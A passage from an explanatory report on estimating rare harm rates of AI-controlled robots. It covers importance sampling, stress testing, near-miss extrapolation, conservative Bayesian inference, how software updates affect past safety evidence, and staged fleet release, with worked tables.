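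Targeted tests can also improve a robot without measuring its harm rate. *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues, 2026), from the robot maker ANYbotics, uses predictions of danger to choose the terrain and events a legged robot practises on.

Importance sampling is harder for long tasks because the weight of a run is the product of the weights at each step. Over 100 steps, weights of 0.9 multiply to about 0.00003 and weights of 1.1 to almost 14,000, so a few runs can dominate the estimate. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer write in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) that existing methods do not scale to systems that make many decisions in a row. They propose a method that adapts its sampling to the current state. Feng and colleagues limited the problem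 by changing the traffic only at a few critical moments.

A robot run by a language model has another source of rare harm, because it may choose differently when it meets the same situation twice. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance of rare outputs from two language models, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. They altered each model's parameters to make the rare output more common, then corrected for the change. They tested the method on over 300 rare events, some with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹. The method could estimate how often a robot's model would choose a dangerous action in a given situation. Testers can calculate the correction because a language model computes the probability of each word it produces, but they have no similar calculation for events outside the model, such as a child reaching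 for a pan.

### Searching for the most likely failure

*Adaptive stress testing* uses a learning program to find failures. The program controls disturbances, such as gusts of wind or the moves of other cars, and gets a reward when the system under test fails. It loses points for unlikely disturbances, so it tends to find the most likely way for the system to fail. Engineers first used the method on aircraft collision-avoidance systems.

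Feng and colleagues included a similar search, but without the penalty for unlikely moves. A network controlled the eight cars nearest to the one under test and got 20 points for each crash. In one crash, three cars together boxed in the test car. An engineer can learn from this crash but can't use it to estimate how often human drivers would do the same.

Adaptive stress testing does not give a harm rate either, because the search program keeps changing its behaviour to get more failures and the results are not weighted. A search that finds no failure doesn't bound the rate, since its runs are neither independent nor drawn from the robot's operating profile. The search is still worth doing before a long test, because a company that finds and fixes a fault early does not have to restart the count of harm-free hours.

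### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses are more common than harms, so a company could try to estimate the harm rate from them. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest values in a set of data, provides a formula. Suppose the robot's hot pan comes within 10 centimetres of a child in 100 out of 10,000 tasks. The share of these near misses in which it comes at least y centimetres closer is approximately:

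(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale, and ξ determines how quickly very close approaches become rare. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). Contact happens when y is 10. With σ at 0.87 centimetres, the formula gives the following predictions.

| ξ | Near misses within 8 cm, out of 100 | Predicted contacts per task |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 7 | none |
| 0 | 10 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.1 | 13 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
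| 0.2 | 15 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ |

The four rows are similar at 8 centimetres, but their predictions for contact range from never to once in 40,000 tasks. An estimate of ξ from 100 near misses has a standard error of about 0.1, so if the best estimate is zero, the data are compatible with all four rows.

The method also assumes that near misses and harms have the same cause. The pan may pass close to a child because the robot is steering around them in a narrow kitchen, but hit a child because sunlight blinds the camera and the robot doesn't see them. Near misses in narrow kitchens are not evidence about how often sunlight causes a collision.

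### How often does each situation occur?

Importance sampling gives the right harm rate only if the testers know how often each situation occurs in use. If they stage a child reaching toward the robot, for example, more test runs would not correct a wrong estimate of how often children reach, because the runs measure only what happens after the child does.

To see about 30 reaches, a company would have to watch 300,000 tasks, or 10,000 hours at two minutes each. Thirty reaches would put the 95% upper bound on their frequency at 1.4 in 10,000 tasks, which raises the bound on scalds from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to about 4 × 10⁻⁷. Since either bound could be wrong, the combined confidence is only 90%. The company could instead film people doing chores without a robot, but a child may be more curious about a robot than about a parent, so the footage could undercount reaches.

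Multiplying separate frequencies takes less observation, but the result can be wrong if the conditions tend to occur together. If hot pans appear in 1% of tasks, a child is in the kitchen for 10% of tasks, and a child near a hot pan reaches for it 10% of the time, the product is one in 10,000. But children often come into the kitchen when someone is cooking. If a child is there for half of the tasks with hot pans, the real frequency is five times higher.

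Open-ended instructions are harder still. Liu and colleagues described a car cutting in by its distance and relative speed, and estimated how often each combination occurs from 11,701 recorded examples. Two numbers can't describe everything a family might ask a robot to do. Two families may use the same words for different jobs, and people will ask for new things as they learn what the robot can do. An instruction nobody has given yet has no recorded frequency, so testers cannot calculate its weight.

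Some researchers believe these frequencies can be estimated well enough. In the simulated traffic that Liu and colleagues used, cars driven by simulated humans crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan police records, and the mix of crash types was similar. This is good evidence that a simulator can reproduce overall crash rates. But the *TeraSim* paper says that the group uses real crash data to set how often dangerous events occur, so the match is partly due to tuning. The group also had no real data to compare with its simulated traffic density, speeds and waiting times. Robot makers have no comparable national record of kitchen accidents for tuning a simulator.

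Capito and colleagues expect standards bodies and regulators to specify the frequencies. Companies could then at least compare their robots on the same terms. But no standard specified them for legged robots, so the team assumed a bell-shaped distribution for its pushes. A published distribution could also be wrong for a particular home.

*Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, an article from DNV, which employs one of Dietrich's co-authors, accepts that the guarantee depends on the assumed operating conditions. It argues that conditional evidence is still valuable if the assumptions are explicit and others can challenge them. This is reasonable for hazards that people can count. If a company publishes its harm rate per reach, anyone can recalculate the bound for a different home.

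## How much can earlier evidence count, and what survives a software update?

The calculations so far mostly use only the robot's test record, but a company usually has other evidence. Its engineers may have checked the protective stop for faults, or an earlier model may have worked in homes for a year. Bayesian statistics combines this evidence with the test record. The company starts with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each possible harm rate before the test. Bayes' theorem multiplies each probability by the chance that a robot with that rate would produce the observed record, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

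### Even odds of lasting as long again

Someone with no opinion about a robot could give every harm rate the same weight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, used this prior to work out what a clean record says about the future. A system with failure rate λ gets through t₀ hours without failure with probability e^(−λt₀), so after a clean test the weights follow that curve. Averaging the chance of t more clean hours, e^(−λt), over those weights gives:

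t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the result is one half, so a robot with 3,000 harm-free hours has an even chance of completing another 3,000 without harm. For a 95% chance, the further period must be only about 158 hours.

The same prior also gives a 95% probability that the harm rate is below 3/t₀, the same bound as the rule of three. Unlike the ordinary confidence level, this 95% is a probability about this particular robot, but it depends on assuming that all rates were equally likely beforehand.

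That assumption is hard to defend. Littlewood and Strigini call their prior "rather unrealistic", and another prior meant to represent total ignorance breaks down when there are no failures, because its probabilities no longer add up to a finite number. The Jeffreys prior, a third common choice, gives more weight to low rates and implies even odds of running without failure for a further period three times as long as the test. Littlewood and Strigini accept that people can quibble about how to represent ignorance, but they argue that no such choice closes a gap of several orders of magnitude between the testing a company can do and the claim it wants to make.

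A strong prior can make up for a short test, as Littlewood and Strigini's main example shows. Suppose an assessor wants to conclude, after only 1,000 failure-free hours, that a system has an even chance of running for a million more. With no prior opinion, the chance would be 0.1%. They searched a flexible family of curves for priors that would raise it to 50%. Before the test, one such prior already gave the system a 46% chance of surviving a million hours, and another gave it 49.9%. In these two cases the test added at most four percentage points, so nearly all the confidence came from the assessor's earlier belief.

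### Using only part of a belief

Few engineers could honestly draw a complete curve of probabilities for a robot's harm rate, and with a clean record the result depends heavily on details of the curve that they would have to invent. *Conservative Bayesian inference* requires less information. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies it to driverless cars. The assessor states a goal, ε, such as a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers, a confidence, θ, that the cars already meet it, and the lowest rate that is physically believable, since a tyre can burst however good the software is.

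Infinitely many priors fit those statements, and the method picks the one that leaves the least confidence in the claim after the test. For a clean record, this prior puts probability θ on the goal itself, the highest rate that still meets it, and the remaining 1 − θ on a rate just above the claimed limit, p. A rate just above the limit lowers confidence the most because a clean test would soon rule out a much more dangerous car, but a car only slightly over the limit is the hardest to tell from a safe one.

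The number of clean miles or hours needed for 95% confidence is then approximately:

ln(19 × (1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

The 19 is 0.95 divided by 0.05. Kalra and Paddock's ordinary calculation requires 275 million miles without a death to show that the cars' death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles, while one who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million.

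The table applies the formula to a robot maker that wants to claim fewer than one harm event per million hours. That claim ordinarily requires 3 million harm-free hours.

| Confidence before the test that the robot meets its goal | Hours needed if the goal is 10⁻⁸ per hour | Hours needed if the goal is 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.2 million | 10.3 million |
| 50% | 3.0 million | 5.9 million |
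| 70% | 2.1 million | 4.2 million |
| 90% | 750,000 | 1.5 million |
| 95% | none | none |

With the stricter goal, the method reduces the testing needed only if the company starts with more than about 49% confidence. If the goal is half the claimed limit, the company needs more than about 81%, because a clean record barely distinguishes a robot at the goal from one at the limit. No amount of clean testing can support a claim of a rate below the goal, because the company has stated no belief about lower rates.

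The last row deserves suspicion because a company that starts out 95% confident can claim 95% confidence without running any tests. A regulator would have to examine that initial belief as closely as any test record.

The reduction in miles also disappears if a death occurs. To show a rate below 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death, the ordinary multiplier of 4.74 gives 1.15 billion miles, while the conservative method requires 3.88 billion, even with 90% prior confidence. The worst prior puts that 90% on the lowest believable rate, one death per 10¹⁵ miles. A death would be almost impossible at that rate, so a single one is strong evidence against the prior belief.

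Weaker claims require a manageable number of trials. A company that is already 90% confident of a harm rate below 1 in 10,000 tasks needs about 830 harm-free tasks, instead of 3,000, to claim a rate below 1 in 1,000.

The worst prior depends on what the company wants to calculate. Zhao and colleagues show that the worst prior for a bound on the rate gives overly optimistic answers when used to estimate the average rate, and the reverse mistake is just as easy to make. The method therefore needs a separate proof for each kind of claim. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, supply such a proof for the chance that software will run without failure in future. Salako and Zhao extended the method to cases where assessors doubt that their tests are independent.

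### What could justify the belief?

A robot maker that wants to start at 90% confidence needs a reason other than the test itself, and physical limits are perhaps the best one. If a robot's motors are too weak to break a bone, engineers can measure that, and the limit holds whatever the learned policy does. But a force limit doesn't prevent scalds from hot soup. Suppose the company is 90% confident about contact injuries and has no opinion about scalds. Then 750,000 clean hours would be enough to claim a contact injury rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour, but the same claim about scalds would still take 3 million. Those hours would also cover contact injuries, so the force limit would save no testing.

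A separate safety monitor, like the simple guard in Littlewood and Rushby's design, covers more kinds of harm. Zhao and colleagues have such monitors in mind when they assume 90% confidence, because engineers can check a simple program by conventional methods but not a large neural network. How well a monitor works depends on the surroundings. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) contrasts a heavy truck in an open mine with a car for sale to the public. The truck does a well-understood job in a closed area, so its monitor could be simple enough to be free of dangerous faults. The paper doesn't claim this for the car, whose hazards are hard to detect and whose passengers expect to arrive on time. A robot arm in a factory cell is like the truck, while a household robot is closer to the car.

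Success with earlier products is a third possible reason. If a company's development method has met its target n times out of n, and the company started with no opinion about the method, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it will succeed next time at:

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

Three successful robots give 80%, and reaching 90% takes eight. These figures also assume that the new robot is like the old ones, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between software products. A robot maker that replaces a scripted controller with a language model would struggle to argue that its earlier successes still apply.

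A company also cannot easily know that an earlier product succeeded. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) note in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* that a company can know only that it scrutinised a past product and saw no failures over a long time. To show with ordinary testing that eight earlier robots each met a goal of 10⁻⁸ harms per hour, the company would need 2.4 billion harm-free hours in total.

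Careful development alone is weak evidence that a robot's harm rate is low. Bishop and colleagues recall that the early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly. The first Ariane 5 rocket carried control software that was certain to destroy it. Both pieces of software came from expensive programmes with extensive checks.

A good development record combined with a long failure-free test supports a stronger claim than either alone but, in Littlewood and Strigini's judgement, not a dramatically stronger one. They concluded that even a company that had built an extremely reliable system would not know it until the system had been in use for a very long time.

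### Finding faults and fixing them

The discussion so far assumes that the robot doesn't change, but engineers usually fix the failures they see. *Reliability growth models* use the times between successive failures to estimate how reliable a program is after the latest fix. These models seem to avoid the rule that a change restarts the count.

Littlewood and Strigini applied one such model to failures of a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time, the model estimated the average time to the next failure at 289 units. After 130 failures and 74,364 units, the estimate was 1,054 units. Total running time had grown nearly 12-fold, but the estimated time to failure had grown less than fourfold. As a result, total running time rose from 22 to 70 times the estimated time to failure.

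This happens because frequent faults appear first and engineers remove them. The remaining faults are rarer, so they take longer to find, and removing each one helps less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Butler and Finelli applied the argument to their extreme target for aircraft, using data from an experiment in which researchers removed bugs from six programs one at a time. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 at the first recorded stage to 0.0008 at the sixth. The points lay roughly on a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so Butler and Finelli extended the line to the target. By that estimate, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years. Across the six programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000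 years. Even for a slow system that handles one input a minute, with tests running 1,000 times faster than real time, it would take 19 to 66 years.

A robot maker's target is less extreme. If a controller handled ten inputs a second and its failure rate followed the same line, reaching 10⁻⁶ failures per hour would mean removing 17 bugs. That would take about 800,000 hours of running in all, about a quarter of the 3 million hours needed for a failure-free test of the finished robot. However, the company would have to extend the line to a failure rate more than 20 million times lower than any in the data, and trust that every fix worked.

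A fix can also add a fault. Littlewood and Strigini call the possible damage "unbounded" and see no remedy except running the repaired program for a long time without a failure caused by the fix. They report that in some large systems, repairs eventually became as likely to make the software worse as better.

Learned policies make this worse because engineers can't remove a single fault from a neural network. They retrain it on more examples, which can change its behaviour in situations unrelated to the original failure. Zhao and colleagues warn that if the latest update had made a car more dangerous, a growth model would not show it until the next failure came surprisingly early.

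They had earlier fitted such models to 51 months of Waymo's records of *disengagements*, the moments when a human driver takes over from the car. They consider the forecasts useful for planning tests, but not for deciding whether a car is safe. Nervous drivers sometimes take over unnecessarily, and some dangerous moments pass without a disengagement. Drivers may also pay less attention as the car improves, so the count can fall because they miss moments when they should take over. Counting how often supervisors stop a company's robots in a pilot scheme would have the same problems.

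### When does an old record count for a new version?

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, note that engineers have long used the failure history of old machines to assess new ones, but that software makes this harder. Suppose a company's household robot has completed 755,000 harm-free hours. That is enough for a claim of 10⁻⁶ per hour because the company began with 90% confidence in the stricter goal in the table above. The company then updates the policy and needs to know how much more testing the new version requires.

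Zhao and colleagues answer this for cars by adding one more belief, the confidence φ that the new version is no more dangerous than the old one. The table shows their formula's results for the robot.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further harm-free hours needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | 210,000 |
| 95% | 790,000 |
| 90% | 1.3 million |
| 80% | 1.9 million |

If the company is 99% sure that the update is harmless, the new version still needs more than a quarter as much testing as the old one did. At 95%, it needs slightly more testing than the old one. At 80%, it needs two and a half times as much, even though the company has a long clean record and thinks the update is probably harmless. One reason is that the company had a direct reason to trust the old version, but trusts the new one only by comparison with the old.

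The old record can even count against the new version. The worst prior includes the possibility that the old robot was excellent and the new one is just over the limit. Each clean hour with the old robot makes this possibility more likely, because it is evidence that the old robot was excellent. In the calculations for cars, adding clean miles for the old version at first reduced the testing the new version needed, but increased it beyond a certain point.

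*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) traces this strange result to how the assessor states the belief. Believing that new versions are usually no worse than old ones gives little assurance about a new version that follows an unusually good old one. The paper proposes a stronger condition, *unconditional improvement*, under which the new version is no worse with probability φ, whatever the old version's true failure rate.

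Under this condition, more clean hours with the old version always help, but the benefit is limited. Even with an endless clean record, the company would begin testing the new version with a prior confidence of φ. A company with 99% confidence in the improvement would then need no further testing for a 95% claim, while one with 90% would need 750,000 hours, as in the first table.

The condition holds when the old version also failed in every situation where the new version fails. The standard example is adding an independent monitor that can only stop the machine, which removes some failures and, if it works as intended, adds none. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues think that mistakes in which an extra safety channel makes a system less safe are quite rare. This is less certain for a household robot than for a car that can brake to a halt, because the robot cannot always stop safely.

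Neither retraining nor replacing the robot's language model with a newer one meets the condition by itself, even if the newer model scores higher on every safety suite. Both are like the paper's example of a plug-in replacement built by better methods, which is better on average but may fail where the old system worked.

To use the old record after retraining, the company would have to show where the new policy's behaviour differs. It could run both policies on situations recorded by the old robot. If they did the same thing in 99% of tasks, any new harm would have to come from the other 1%. A limit of one new harm per million tasks then allows one per 10,000 changed tasks, so the company would need 30,000 harm-free trials of those tasks instead of 3 million trials of ordinary tasks. This works best for small updates. After a change of language model, almost every task may differ in some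 detail, and the recordings can't contain situations that only the new policy would get into, such as a cup left where the old one never put it.

A simple monitor doesn't remove the need for this comparison. According to Bishop and colleagues, how well a monitor works can be measured only in relation to the particular vehicle it watches. A monitor that caught nearly all of the old policy's mistakes might miss more of the new policy's mistakes, because they are different.

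### Releasing robots in stages

A company that can't prove a very low harm rate before release may still be able to show that the next few months will probably be safe. Bishop and colleagues describe "bootstrapping" confidence from there, with each period of safe operation justifying more operation in the next, as long as the fleet never grows faster than the evidence allows.

The calculation starts from one belief, a probability P that the system has no dangerous faults and would never cause harm. Strigini and Povyakalo derived the formula behind it. If the system does have faults and its harm rate is λ, the chance of t more harm-free hours after T harm-free ones is:

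(P + (1 − P) × e^(−λ(T + t))) / (P + (1 − P) × e^(−λT))

Because λ is unknown, the method uses the value that gives the lowest chance of no harm over the next t hours. A very high λ would almost certainly have caused harm already, and a very low one is unlikely to cause any in t hours, so the worst value lies in between. For P = 82% and a future period as long as the past one, the worst value is about 0.74/T, which gives a 95% chance of no harm in the future period.

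Bishop and colleagues tabulate the prior confidence needed for a 95% chance of no harm in the next period.

| Length of the next period compared with the record so far | Prior confidence needed |
|---|---|
| One-fifth as long | 50% |
| Half as long | 72% |
| As long | 82% |
| 5 times as long | 92% |
| 100 times as long | 95% |

A company's record can provide much of the evidence for a claim that goes only slightly beyond it. For a claim that goes far beyond the record, the company must already believe nearly everything it wants to show, as in Littlewood and Strigini's million-hour example.

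Suppose the maker of the household robot has 82% prior confidence and 10,000 harm-free hours from supervised trials. It accepts a 5% chance of a harm in each stage. Each month, it can then operate its robots for as many hours as it has recorded so far, which doubles the record. Each robot works two hours a day, or 60 hours a month.

| Month | Harm-free hours before it | Robots allowed | Chance of a harm by the end of the month if the true rate is 10⁻⁶ per hour | The same if it is 10⁻⁵ per hour |
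|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 167 | 1% | 10% |
| 2 | 20,000 | 333 | 3% | 26% |
| 3 | 40,000 | 667 | 7% | 50% |
| 4 | 80,000 | 1,333 | 14% | 78% |
| 5 | 160,000 | 2,667 | 27% | 95% |
| 6 | 320,000 | 5,333 | 47% | 99.8% |
| 7 | 640,000 | 10,667 | 72% | almost 100% |

If nobody is harmed, the company will have 1.28 million harm-free hours after seven months. A fixed fleet of 100 robots would take more than 17 years to collect as many.

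The company's total risk over the seven stages is at most 18%, rather than the 30% that 5% per stage would suggest, because the company believes there is an 82% probability that the robot never harms anyone. The last two columns show what happens if that belief is wrong. A robot with a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, roughly the average for injuries at work, would probably hurt someone by the third or fourth month, when the company has about a thousand robots in homes. If the company had released all 10,667 robots in the first month, they would have caused an average of six injuries in that month alone. Staged release therefore limits how many people a harmful robot hurts, but the first customers are still at risk.

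It is hard to believe that a household robot has an 82% chance of having no dangerous faults. Bishop and colleagues allow a looser version, in which the company believes only that the harm rate is below a very small limit. With a limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour, the looser version adds at most about 0.6 percentage points to the risk in month 7, when the fleet works 640,000 hours. In later stages the added risk would be too large to ignore, and the company would need new evidence to lower the limit.

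Even with strong prior confidence, the evidence covers a growing fleet for only a short time. In an example with vehicles for a closed site, Bishop and colleagues assume 92% prior confidence. Running five vehicles for two years justifies ten more years for the same five. If production then starts at ten vehicles a month, the period covered drops to about ten months. Starting at three a month and increasing to ten after a year keeps it above 15 months. A company that plans production before checking the evidence could end up with a larger fleet than its safety case supports.

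The argument also assumes that later homes resemble the earlier ones. The first buyers of a household robot may be enthusiasts without small children, so their failure-free record would be weak support for a larger release to families. A software update in month 4 raises all the problems of the previous section, so the company would have to either hold back ordinary improvements during the release or show that each one met the condition for unconditional improvement.

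The method cannot continue after a harm, because the calculation rests on the company's belief that the robot would never hurt anyone. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early on, when an accident would be a strong sign of trouble, but acknowledge that even an acceptably safe product will eventually have one. A robot that exactly met a claim of 10⁻⁶ per hour would have a 72% chance of a harm within the seven months. The company should therefore decide before release what it will do after the first injury. If the injury happened in month 7 and the robot stayed unchanged, the ordinary method for one harm event would still bound the rate at about 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.
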